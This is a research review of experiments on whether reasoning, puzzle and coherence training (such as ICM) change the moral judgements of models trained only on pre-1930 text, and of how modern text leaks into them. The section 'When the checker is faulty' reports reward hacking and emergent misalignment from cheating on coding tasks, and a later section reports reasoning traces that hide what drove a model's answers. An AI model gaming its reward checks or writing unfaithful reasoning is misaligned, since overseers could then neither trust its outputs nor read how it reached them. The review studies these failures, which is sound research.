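Hla's general reasoning training hardly carried over to physics, but a larger modern model's training in mathematics did carry over to other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, applied GRPO to the base version of Qwen3-14B, using only mathematics problems and rewarding only correct answers. The model's average score rose from 27.7% to 53.8% on four mathematics tests and from 36.6% to 46.2% on three tests of science, programming and medicine. Its score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Its average also rose, from 45.7% to 53.2%, on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

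Another copy of the model learned by imitating a larger model's solutions to the same kind of problem. It did nearly as well on mathematics, at 49.8%, but fell to 21.1% on the tasks that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues saw the same contrast in more than twenty existing models. Most that were good at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other tasks, but those trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred them better.

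None of the twelve tests was about morality. The researchers also found that, in mathematical answers, reinforcement learning mainly made logical connectives such as "But" and "So" more likely, while imitation affected many words unrelated to the task. If training on puzzles affects a period model the same way, it will write "but" more often after stating a belief and otherwise keep its vocabulary and opinions. The "but" could introduce an objection to the belief or an excuse for it.

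The instruction examples that teach a model to converse may matter more than the puzzles. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with a model trained further on compassion for animals, then fine-tuned copies on different sets of examples. General examples of helpful answers lowered the score on an English test of moral reasoning by 25.5 percentage points, while copies fine-tuned on programming examples kept more of their compassion for animals in every language tested, though neither set was meant to teach ethics. A researcher who compares a period model before and after puzzle training should therefore use the same instruction examples for both versions.

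### Scoring the argument as well as the verdict

A model can reach an acceptable verdict for bad reasons, so some newer benchmarks score the reasoning itself. One of these, *MoReBench* (2025), has 1,000 moral scenarios. For each scenario, specialists in moral philosophy listed at least twenty criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted them by importance. In a case about an AI counsellor, for example, the reasoning should consider what the system owes to patients who rely on it. A model judge checks each criterion separately.

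The thinking of fourteen reasoning models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. The models' morality scores correlated only weakly with their scores in mathematics, programming and general reasoning (between −0.25 and 0.22), so the researchers conclude that skill in technical subjects doesn't predict skill in moral reasoning.

That conclusion is a little too strong. With only fourteen models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The researchers also point to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is excellent at mathematics but met only 27% of the logical criteria, but for commercial models like this one they mostly had to score a summary of the thinking. When they scored Gemini's final answers, it met 67.5%, slightly above the average. They also compared different models, so they couldn't isolate the effect of training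 one model on mathematics.

A high score also doesn't mean that a model criticizes anything. In thirty scenarios, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets received almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55. That is sensible for a benchmark of reasoning quality, but a period model whose score rose after puzzle training might only have learned to write a better defence of excluding women from the vote.

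Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that MoReBench underrates the models. For 100 of the scenarios, they asked models to list what a good analysis should contain, as the philosophers had done. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points, while its ordinary answers had scored 70.9%. The lists from Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, covered 81.2%, while its answers had scored 54.4%.

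So the large model was only slightly better at identifying what matters, but much better at putting it into an answer. Listing considerations is easier, because a list can cover many points without weighing any of them. Still, a researcher should ask a small period model for lists as well as verdicts. Llama was trained on modern ethics, whereas a period model's list would contain the considerations people recognized in its era.

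### The same model with and without thinking

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, measured the effect of thinking by switching it on and off in each of five models. Each model judged 100 moral scenarios three times in each mode, and Madur took the majority verdict. Madur also asked the models which ethical theory their answers followed.

| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdict changed | Stated theory changed |
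|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of these changes are probably noise, because a model's three answers in the same mode disagreed on as many as seven scenarios. Claude did hardly any thinking, so we can learn little from its result. Even so, all five models changed their stated justification more often than their verdict. Many of the scenarios were classics such as the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The models were almost certainly trained on philosophers' views of these scenarios.

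One part of Madur's test comes close to testing consistency. Ten cases each had three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's nationality or religion, and each model received the versions separately. DeepSeek gave conflicting verdicts in three of the ten cases without thinking and in one with thinking. GPT-5.5 and Qwen went from two cases to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one.

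This is mildly encouraging, although for GPT-5.5 and Qwen the improvement is only one case. Thinking seems to help a model treat like cases alike even when it is given only one of them. But these models had learned from modern text that nationality and religion rarely justify different treatment. A model trained on Virginia's statutes would have learned that race justifies it, and careful thinking might make the model apply that rule more reliably.

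*HarvestBench* (2026) supports this worry. It tests whether AI agents will give something up to avoid driving over animals during a harvest. When the agents were told to act morally, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 20.3% of the animals at its lowest thinking setting and 10.2% at its highest. Claude Opus 4.8 drove over 0.6% at every setting, so it had little room to improve. Without the moral instruction, more thinking made no difference. More thinking helped Sonnet apply a principle it had been given, but a period model would have to find the principle for itself.

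Thinking can also help a model act on its own judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied cases where a model considers an action wrong but chooses it anyway when under pressure. Asking the model to think first about what was at stake made it choose the wrong action less often. With OLMo-3, the probability of the wrong choice was 0.112 lower after moral thinking than after an unrelated task of the same length, which controlled for the extra text. Naming the relevant norm without further reasoning produced about a third of the effect.

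This resembles the conflict Douglass described between what Americans professed and what they did. It suggests that thinking might help a period model follow a principle it affirms. But the models in the experiment already considered the specific action wrong, whereas a typical 1913 model might affirm that taxpayers should vote and also approve of denying women the vote.

More thinking doesn't consistently shift moral verdicts in one direction. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 285 dilemmas in which a model could put the protection of one subject ahead of the overall consequences. Higher thinking settings made several models, but not all, less likely to do so. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning models were more decisive than its other models but not more utilitarian. They gave the same answer on whether to divert the trolley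 however the question was worded.

### Reasoning and stereotypes

Social bias is closer to the prejudices in a period corpus than trolley problems are. BBQ, a common test of social bias, uses questions about people from different social groups. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man, and the model is asked which is forgetful. The unambiguous version of the passage includes the answer, while the ambiguous version leaves it out, so the model should reply that it can't tell.

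*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared three ordinary models with similar ones that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Each pair of numbers in the table lists the ordinary model first and the reasoning model second. A lower bias score is better.

| Model family | Ambiguous: accuracy | Ambiguous: bias | Unambiguous: accuracy | Unambiguous: bias |
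|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92.9 → 84.3 | 3.4 → 6.6 | 83.6 → 86.2 | 10.8 → 5.9 |
| Llama 8B | 80.0 → 78.9 | 7.1 → 7.9 | 87.7 → 90.5 | 5.4 → 7.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.7 → 91.7 | 1.0 → 5.2 | 89.7 → 95.4 | 3.7 → 1.2 |

The reasoning models were more accurate when the passage contained the answer, but less accurate and more reliant on stereotypes when it didn't. One plausible explanation is that nearly every mathematics problem has an answer, so a model trained on them learns to produce one, and uses a stereotype when the passage doesn't give enough information. The two models in each pair also differ in the rest of their post-training, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

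Other studies also give little reason to expect reasoning to remove prejudice. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025), which tested similar pairs, describes bias growing as the reasoning proceeds. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that writing out a chain of thought didn't reduce gender bias in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model or in QwQ, a related reasoning model. It also found that reasoning about BBQ's ambiguous passages contained word-for-word text from the unambiguous ones, so models may do well on this test partly from memory.

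These models were trained on text that included modern arguments against stereotyping, but they still relied on stereotypes. A 1913 corpus contains more stereotypes and fewer such arguments, so puzzle training could worsen a period model's prejudices. A researcher could reduce the risk by including puzzles that lack a necessary fact and rewarding the answer "it cannot be determined".

### Naming norms that deserve questioning

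All these tests put a particular case to the model. In an informal experiment posted on a web forum, the experimenter instead asked models to name present-day taboos that might deserve moral questioning, without suggesting any. The prompt gave the historical example of Casimir Liszinski, a Polish nobleman executed for atheism in 1689, and excluded any view that a large group already defends openly. Three Claude models and two OpenAI models each answered ten times.

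The experimenter scored the answers by himself, partly by asking whether he would feel comfortable contradicting the supposed taboo in public. The models often named real taboos. GPT-4o did worst, and the reasoning models seemed to name fewer false taboos, but ten answers per model are too few for a reliable comparison. An earlier version of the prompt led one model to claim it is taboo to say that people can have deeper relationships with each other than with dogs.

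The models may have memorized their answers, because writers have published lists of taboo ideas. Naming a taboo is also easier than working out whether it is justified. Still, the question suits a period model, because it doesn't imply that any particular practice is unjust. A researcher would need to search the corpus for earlier criticism of each norm the model named.

### When the checker is faulty

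Training on mathematics problems can affect a model's values if the answer checker is easy to fool, even if the problems contain no moral opinions. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that learning to exploit flawed rewards in coding tasks changed a model's behaviour well beyond those tasks, in ways nobody had rewarded.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a milder effect. After fine-tuning on examples of cheating in coding tasks, GPT-4o gave no answers that counted as misaligned on the main test. But an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active than in a comparison model. Perhaps learning to cheat on one task makes a model write more like the dishonest characters in its training text, but the change is at first too small to show in its answers to ordinary questions.

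*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends checking answers with a program wherever possible, because a model can find and exploit the errors of a learned judge. A carelessly written program can be exploited too. For example, the answer to the cloth problem was 18 shillings. If the program accepts any reply that contains "18", the model can earn the reward by listing every number from 10 to 30. Training would then teach it to cover all the possibilities, and it might answer a question about the vote by endorsing every position.

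A period model might also start to imitate the swindlers and cynics in the novels it was trained on. Such characters often sneer at conventional morality, so a researcher could mistake the imitation for moral criticism. A few misprints in an answer key are less dangerous, because no single trick would earn the reward across many problems. A sensible precaution is to read a sample of the rewarded answers during training, before asking the model about morals.

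### Does the written reasoning produce the verdict?

A puzzle-trained model might explain that it is inconsistent to tax women while denying them the vote. But it may have reached the verdict "unjust" before writing the first line and then produced an argument to fit. Human authors often know their conclusion before they begin an essay, and a model trained on their essays could learn to write the same way.

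The reasoning that modern models write often omits what influenced their answers. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites Chen and colleagues (2025) as showing that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 routinely write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached their answers. A common way to detect this is to add a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning, the reasoning is incomplete.

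*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar failures without planted hints. Models sometimes give the same answer to two contradictory questions and argue for it differently each time. Reasoning models still do this, but less often than other models.

A model's moral language can be a poor guide to its choices. Kasat and colleagues gave thirteen models six well-known dilemmas and used another model to sort more than 600 answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. About 86% fell in the top two stages, which appeal to abstract principles, compared with roughly 20% for people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. Some models argued from high principle but chose an action that fits a lower stage, though this mismatch was smallest in large models trained to reason. A period model's training text includes plenty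 of sermons, so it could appeal to high principle just as readily.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 600 trolley problems. Reasoning written before the verdict tended to appeal to duties, while explanations written afterwards focused more on consequences.

The most troubling evidence comes from *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), a study in which thinking improved the answers. The researchers gave models dilemmas where being honest has a downside. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and you will lose a raise if you correct the mistake. Models from several families were more likely to recommend honesty after thinking, and generally more so the longer they thought. The researchers then gave another model the reasoning up to just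 before it revealed the decision, and asked that model to predict the decision. It was right about 97% of the time for honest decisions but only 53% of the time for dishonest ones, hardly better than guessing.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers are more stable than dishonest ones. Rewording the question, sampling a new answer or adding noise inside the model turned dishonest answers honest much more often than the other way round. On this account, thinking helps partly because it disturbs the model until it settles on its stable answer, regardless of the content of its reasoning. If a period model's stable answer is the conventional view of its era, longer thinking could lead it to drop an occasional criticism and return to defending that view.

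The truncation test from *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* can also show when a moral verdict forms. A researcher could stop the 1913 model after each sentence and measure the probability it gives to "unjust". If that probability is 0.85 at the start and stays there, a later sentence about taxes didn't produce the verdict. If it stays near 0.30 and jumps to 0.80 after the sentence stating the contradiction, that sentence probably contributed. The researcher could also change "many women pay taxes" to "no woman pays taxes" in the reasoning. If the model is still just as likely to call the exclusion unjust, the contradiction wasn't essential.

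*MoReBench* took the editing test further by replacing three models' thinking with an expert's argument for the opposite choice. The models then changed their choice in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 1% to 10% when the argument supported the choice they had already made. This shows that the text in the thinking can influence a verdict, but the reasons a model writes itself may still have no effect.

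*Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this by avoiding text that the model would be unlikely to write. The method goes back to a chosen sentence, samples many continuations from the model, and keeps those that express the meaning being tested. With a period model, researchers could compare continuations that mention women's taxes with those that don't. If both kinds condemned the exclusion equally often, the argument about taxes probably had little effect on the model's judgement.

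Truncating a model's reasoning can also mislead. In *Principled Under Pressure*, OLMo-3 rarely finished thinking within 512 tokens. When the researchers let it continue to 2,048 tokens on sixteen scenarios, four verdicts changed, in both directions. An early verdict also does not prove that the model made no inference, because the model does much computation before it writes anything. A capable model might infer "many women should vote" from "taxpayers should vote" and "many women pay taxes" without writing out so short a step, and researchers relying on a truncation test would then dismiss a genuine critique.

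## Experiments that train a model to agree with itself

Puzzle training never scores what a model writes about morals, so any change in its moral views must be a side effect of learning to solve puzzles. Coherence training instead rewards the model when its moral judgements agree with one another.

The best-known method of this kind is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* as a way to train models on tasks that people can't grade reliably.

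### How ICM labels a list of claims

The researcher starts with a base model and a list of claims, each followed by the words "I think this claim is". The model can continue with "true" or "false". A search program then looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = weight × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the program hides one label, gives the model all the other labelled claims, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the natural logarithms of the probabilities. The total would be zero if the model predicted every label with certainty, and it becomes more negative as the labels get harder to predict.

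The program counts contradictions using a rule that the researchers wrote in advance about pairs of claims. For example, two different answers to one arithmetic problem can't both be correct. Without such a rule, the program might label everything "true", because identical labels are easy to predict.

A thousand claims have more possible sets of labels than any computer could try, so the program builds up a good set step by step:

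1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it whichever label the model finds more likely, given the labels so far. The program can also return to a claim it has already labelled and correct an early mistake.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination of labels for those two claims and choose the one with the best score.
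4. Keep the result if the score has risen. If it has fallen, keep the result with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step stops the search from settling on a set of labels too soon. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first iteration and a 2% chance at the thousandth. After the search, the researchers can fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

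Llama 3.1 8B learned to recognize correct solutions to grade-school math problems almost as well from ICM's labels (77.0% accuracy) as from the true ones (78.1%). On a test of judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, a larger Llama scored 68.0% with ICM's labels and 65.5% with human annotators' labels.

Later work makes these results look less remarkable. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that prompting a base model with a few randomly labeled examples closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between the unaided model and one prompted with many correct examples. The examples apparently help by showing the model what the task is. A simple method that fed the model's predictions back to it and removed contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. The researchers also failed to reproduce ICM's results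 with the official code. In one run, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

### Three claims about women and the vote

Suppose a researcher gives ICM three claims:

- Every taxpayer should have a vote.
- It is right that women have no vote.
- A woman's place is in the home.

The researcher also tells the program that the first two contradict each other, because many women pay taxes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model predicts labels as if it were guessing the opinions of one of 100 period authors. The numbers are invented.

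| Taxpayers should vote | Women's exclusion is right | Woman's place is the home | Authors | Predictability | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 60 | −0.45 | −1.45 | −23.3 |
| False | True | True | 24 | −1.25 | −1.25 | −62.6 |
| True | False | False | 9 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −28.8 |
| True | False | True | 7 | −3.09 | −3.09 | −154.3 |

The top row shows how the calculation works. Of the 84 authors who accept the second and third claims, 60 also accept the first, so the model gives that label a probability of 60/84 = 0.71. It gives the second label 60/67 = 0.90 and the third 60/60 = 1. The logarithms are −0.34, −0.11 and 0, which add up to −0.45. The row contains one contradiction, so its score drops by another point.

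With a weight of 1, the suffragists' views in the third row score best, but the search may not find them. Suppose it starts by randomly labelling the claim about the home "true". The model then labels the other two claims "true", which triggers the contradiction rule. The program keeps the first label and compares ways to resolve the contradiction by relabelling the other two claims. Rejecting the principle about taxpayers scores −1.25, and rejecting the exclusion of women scores −3.09. The program therefore rejects the principle, and later steps lead back to the same labels. If the first random label had been "false", the search would have ended with the suffragists' views.

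With a weight of 50, Wen and colleagues' starting value, the contradictory top row scores highest. At that weight, avoiding a contradiction raises the score no more than increasing the probability of a single label from 0.50 to 0.51. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so they added the repair step.

The bottom row shows the smallest critical change, which is to reject the exclusion and keep the other two beliefs. This combination scores worst at both weights. Few authors held it, and each of its labels makes one of the others look unlikely.

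### Moral judgements without human labels

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to morality in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B.

Their first test used 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers. A typical item is the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. ICM's labels matched the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time for every model. Without ICM, the smaller Llama scored only slightly above chance and the larger one about 75%. ICM also scored higher than the chat versions of the same models. Fine-tuning the base models on ICM's labels improved them a little further, and three of the four then did slightly better than models fine-tuned on human labels.

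The second test used ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 short scenarios that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. Crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the scenarios, and others checked the labels. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped items on which too few annotators agreed. Alizadeh and colleagues tested four of the dataset's five areas. They list 1,024 items for each area but give a total of 2,024 in their text. The table shows the accuracy of three base models without and with ICM, where the paper reports it.

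| Area of ETHICS | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65% → 86% | – | 67% → 96% |
| Duties and justice | about 58% → 80% | under 80% → 94% | – |
| Utilitarianism | 52% → 60% | 76% → 82% | 49% → 60% |

The utilitarian items require comparing two experiences and choosing the more pleasant one. Only models fine-tuned on human labels did better than ICM overall, and fine-tuning on ICM's own labels closed most of that gap.

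It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from coherence. The study didn't include the simpler methods that Shrivastava and colleagues tried, so showing the models some examples of the task may account for much of it.

The third test, on social bias, combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". The base models gave the wrong answer to 11.97% of them on average, the chat models to 9.85%, and ICM to 4.1%. Errors fell most for groups defined by race, appearance, continent of origin or wealth, and least for those defined by religion, sexual orientation or gender identity.

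This result is encouraging but ambiguous. The test counts denying that a group has a right as an error, even where a government withholds that right. The 213 versions of each statement differ only in the name of the group, so giving them all the same label makes every label easy to predict. ICM may have reduced bias simply by making the answers uniform.

If a period model affirms a right for most groups, ICM's push for uniformity might extend it to the rest, much as Singer's escalator would. But a 1913 corpus also contains regular exceptions for women, paupers and colonial subjects, and a model can easily predict these, so ICM would not favor removing them.

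### Why the method suits a period model

ICM needs no modern judge, answer key or teacher. It also works on base models, so a researcher can skip modern instruction examples. The claims for the model to label could come from period debates. The researcher could compare ICM's labels with the model's separate answers to each claim, to see which judgements change when the model has to fit them together.

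Period models may be too small for ICM. Wen and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, ICM did moderately worse than true labels with an 8-billion-parameter model and about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one, although the smaller model was enough for grade-school mathematics. The largest period model has 13 billion parameters. ICM also requires the model to read many labelled claims at once, and GPT-1900's context window of 2,048 tokens would hold only about 70 short ones.

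None of the studies described here used a period model. The closest known attempt, in which Hla rewarded GPT-1900 for its own certainty, collapsed within a few dozen steps. It did not penalize contradictions.

### Why it may entrench the era's consensus

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models contain moral reasoning abilities that ICM can bring out. They used ICM to find the labels that fitted together best for models trained on recent text, then checked those labels against the opinions of recent annotators in ETHICS, which leaves out cases people disagreed about. A high score therefore shows that ICM recovered the consensus of the models' own time, whether or not it also brought out moral reasoning. If ICM works equally well on a 1913 model, it should recover the consensus of 1913.

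Theoretical work suggests the same conclusion. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies a close relative of ICM's score that predicts each answer from the previous ones instead of from all the others. This score measures how briefly one could describe the whole set of answers to someone who has the model. The paper proves an accuracy guarantee that is strongest when the model closely approximates the process that produced the true answers. A period model approximates the people who wrote its training text, so the guarantee would mostly concern how those people would have answered.

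The length of a description depends on what the model expects, so a preference for brevity does not necessarily favour criticism. "Every taxpayer votes" has fewer words than "every taxpayer votes, except women", but if the model gives the exception a probability of 0.9, including it takes 0.15 bits and leaving it out takes 3.3.

However, the most coherent set of answers need not contain the most popular answer to each question. In an example from the same paper, the most common pair of sauces is mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, chosen by 30% of people, even though mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 35% each. ICM's score can be higher for a much smaller group, provided its members' opinions predict one another well. This is why the nine suffragists in the invented example come close to the sixty conventional authors on predictability. ICM could therefore select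 a dissenting outlook. But the model would then be reproducing a set of opinions that period dissenters had already put together, and a criticism that nobody had made would still score badly.

Wen and colleagues found a related limit, which they call salience. They tested ICM on pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A 1913 model has learned the word "unjust", but the concept it learned may be closer to "what respectable people condemn".

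*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers asked models to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect, using several methods that need no labels for the task. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political side better than the facts. They also assigned about as much confidence to answers on political value judgements as to answers on mathematics. The study didn't test ICM, but it included a similar method that feeds a model's predictions back to it. A period model asked which laws are unjust might similarly sort them by party or church.

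### Who decides what contradicts what

The contradiction penalty is the part of the score that could favour criticism, because it can make a popular set of beliefs score lower than a less popular one. But it never favours a particular side of a contradiction. Wen and colleagues illustrate their score with four claims, including "lying is more harmless than honesty" and its reverse. Logic requires exactly one of this pair to be true but doesn't determine which, so the preference for honesty has to come from the model's training text. If the pair were "slavery is kinder than freedom" and its reverse, a model trained on planters' writings could choose the first without contradicting itself.

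The penalty also covers only pairs of claims, but the contradictions that matter most for moral criticism often involve more than two. "Taxpayers should vote" and "it is right that women have no vote" are compatible until someone adds that women pay taxes. Any three of the four beliefs about slavery are consistent, so checking pairs would not reveal the contradiction among all four. Someone has to do the inference first and give the program the result, but that inference is much of what a consistency-based critique is supposed to do.

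Writing the consistency rule can also leak answers. On TruthfulQA, the larger model reached 90.9% accuracy with ICM's labels, compared with 92.0% with the true labels. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the consistency rule for this test came from the answer key. It required two answers to a question to share a label whenever the key gave them the same one. A model that recognized one answer as false could then use the rule to label the rest correctly.

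A moral version of this leak would be harder to notice. A researcher who marks "all men are created equal" and "slavery is permissible" as contradictory assumes Douglass's reading of "men" and rules out Taney's before the search begins. Using a modern model to mark the contradictions doesn't solve this. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in the moral answers of three modern models and found them in up to 78% of the pairs they compared. They had agents based on Google's Gemini, together with human annotators, translate the answers into formal logic. Translators like these would have to decide what "men" means in a period text, and they would probably read it as modern readers do.

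The safest rule uses only direct negations, such as "it is right that women have no vote" and "it is wrong that women have no vote". It involves no modern moral judgement, but it can't detect conflicts between different beliefs. A researcher could also use conflicts that people pointed out at the time, provided the list includes those that defenders of slavery raised, such as Fitzhugh's complaint about profit and interest. A list of only the abolitionists' examples would put more pressure on the defenders' beliefs.

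It would be more interesting to let the period model find the conflicts itself. Puzzle training might help here, because a model that has practised logic could be better at noticing that three claims can't all be true. A program could check the logic once someone had written each claim in symbols. If the model also did this translation, modern moral judgements would stay out of the reward, but existing period models are probably too weak to do it reliably.

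### When a model rewards its own arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* describes a form of coherence training that rewards arguments instead of labels. Researchers at Google DeepMind took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. In each, a logic program had confirmed that the character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma, compared every pair in both orders, and received a reward for the arguments it preferred.

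The trained model was more consistent on ambiguous moral choices, where reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But it still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%), and it accepted a questionable framing more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%). Its accuracy at choosing the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

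The reward favoured arguments with words such as "must" and "should", and the model learned to use these words more often. The logic program could confirm that two duties conflicted but could not represent that one mattered more, so the model's own preferences determined how each conflict was resolved. In a period model, those preferences would come from period text.

These results come from one small modern model, and the researchers trained each version only once. The results suggest that a rise in consistency shouldn't count as evidence of better moral judgement. They also suggest that a period model trained this way might firmly condemn excluding women from the vote when a suffragist phrased the question, and defend it just as firmly when an opponent did.

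## How modern values can enter a period model

A period model that starts to condemn its era after reasoning training may have learned to do so from material written after its cutoff. Developers try to prevent this leakage, but several have reported failures. Modern material can enter at every stage of training, from selecting the texts to selecting the final model.

### Later documents in the training text

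talkie-1930's training text was supposed to end on 31 December 1930. When Levine and colleagues asked the model who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his New Deal laws, two of them with the wrong year. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Modern text can enter the training data because a document may have the wrong date in its catalogue, or a later edition may add an introduction or footnotes to an old text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book given an updated preface in 1960. The developers had filtered the text with a classifier that looked for anachronistic phrases in each document. Such a filter can catch "United Nations" in the preface, but it will probably miss a sentence in which the 1960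 editor calls the author prejudiced, because people used that word long before 1930.

TypewriterLM's answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 came from a misdated serial. Luo and colleagues identify the likely source as the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. Similarly, the model's answer that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 probably came from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. They have not yet found the source of a third answer, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. The Civil Rights answer came from the first version of the model, and the second version does not exactly reproduce it.

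The passage in the House journal credits Martin Luther King and those who joined him with bringing about the Act. So the model could have learned approval of the Act along with its date, and it does say in its answer that the Act "expanded freedom of choice". This leak is easy to detect with a question about 1964. But if the same passage had made the model more critical of segregated railway carriages, nobody could tell from its answer alone, because people already criticized such carriages before 1913.

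Modern values can also enter a period model through transcription. Newer software for reading scanned pages uses modern AI models, which make fewer mistakes than older software. But Levine and colleagues found that these models sometimes insert modern facts into the text. The group is developing its own transcription system for historical documents.

Daniel Göttlich, one of the developers of the Ranke-4B models, described his team's precautions on the forum Hacker News, under a post by iamwil (2025), *History LLMs*. They drop a document if its source gives an uncertain date, and use the latest date if several are possible. During training, they also check that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it. These rules are stricter than a phrase filter, but they would not catch a 1965 volume whose only recorded date is 1789.

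Later values can also affect a corpus that contains no later text, because later people decided what to keep. TypewriterLM's training text includes five pamphlets from a collection of American Revolutionary writing that the historian Bernard Bailyn published in 1965. The pamphlets make up only about 80,000 of the 54 billion tokens, but nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, which also depend on many people's decisions about what to preserve.

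*History LLMs*, a blog article by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth about a workshop they organized in Zurich, reports a similar argument by Ahmad, one of the participants. He argued that period models reflect inequalities in what documents survive and which of them institutions digitize. If librarians preferred abolitionist books to defences of slavery, a model trained on their collection would be more exposed to abolitionist arguments than most readers were at the time.

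### What the leak tests can detect

Luo and colleagues tested for leakage in two ways, using 2,344 events of 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. The first test measures how surprising a model finds a description of an event and its year. They calculate this in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length in bytes

A 50-byte description with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ therefore scores 60/50 = 1.2. If the cutoff has worked, descriptions of later events should score higher.

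The second test extends the earlier test of recall of past events to events after the cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model from Google, judges the answers. The earlier figures included only answers that gave the correct year, while the table includes any answer that adds correct, specific information to the description in the question. The figures for talkie-1930, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 are for versions trained to answer questions, while TimeCapsuleLLM is a base model.

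| Model | Surprise before cutoff | Surprise after cutoff | Events recalled from before cutoff | Events recalled from after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1.23 | 1.62 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1.54 | 2.19 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1.67 | 2.25 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.65 | 1.96 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Surprise rises after the cutoff for every model, but this is weak evidence that a model's training data is free of later text, because an average over thousands of events barely changes when a few of them leak into the data. Levine and colleagues found the same pattern with talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, although the model had learned about Roosevelt and the United Nations.

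The recall test can find individual leaks only if the model is good at recalling what it has read. TimeCapsuleLLM has the best leakage score because it recalls almost nothing from any period. It might still have scored zero if its developers had mistakenly included an encyclopedia from 1990 in its training data.

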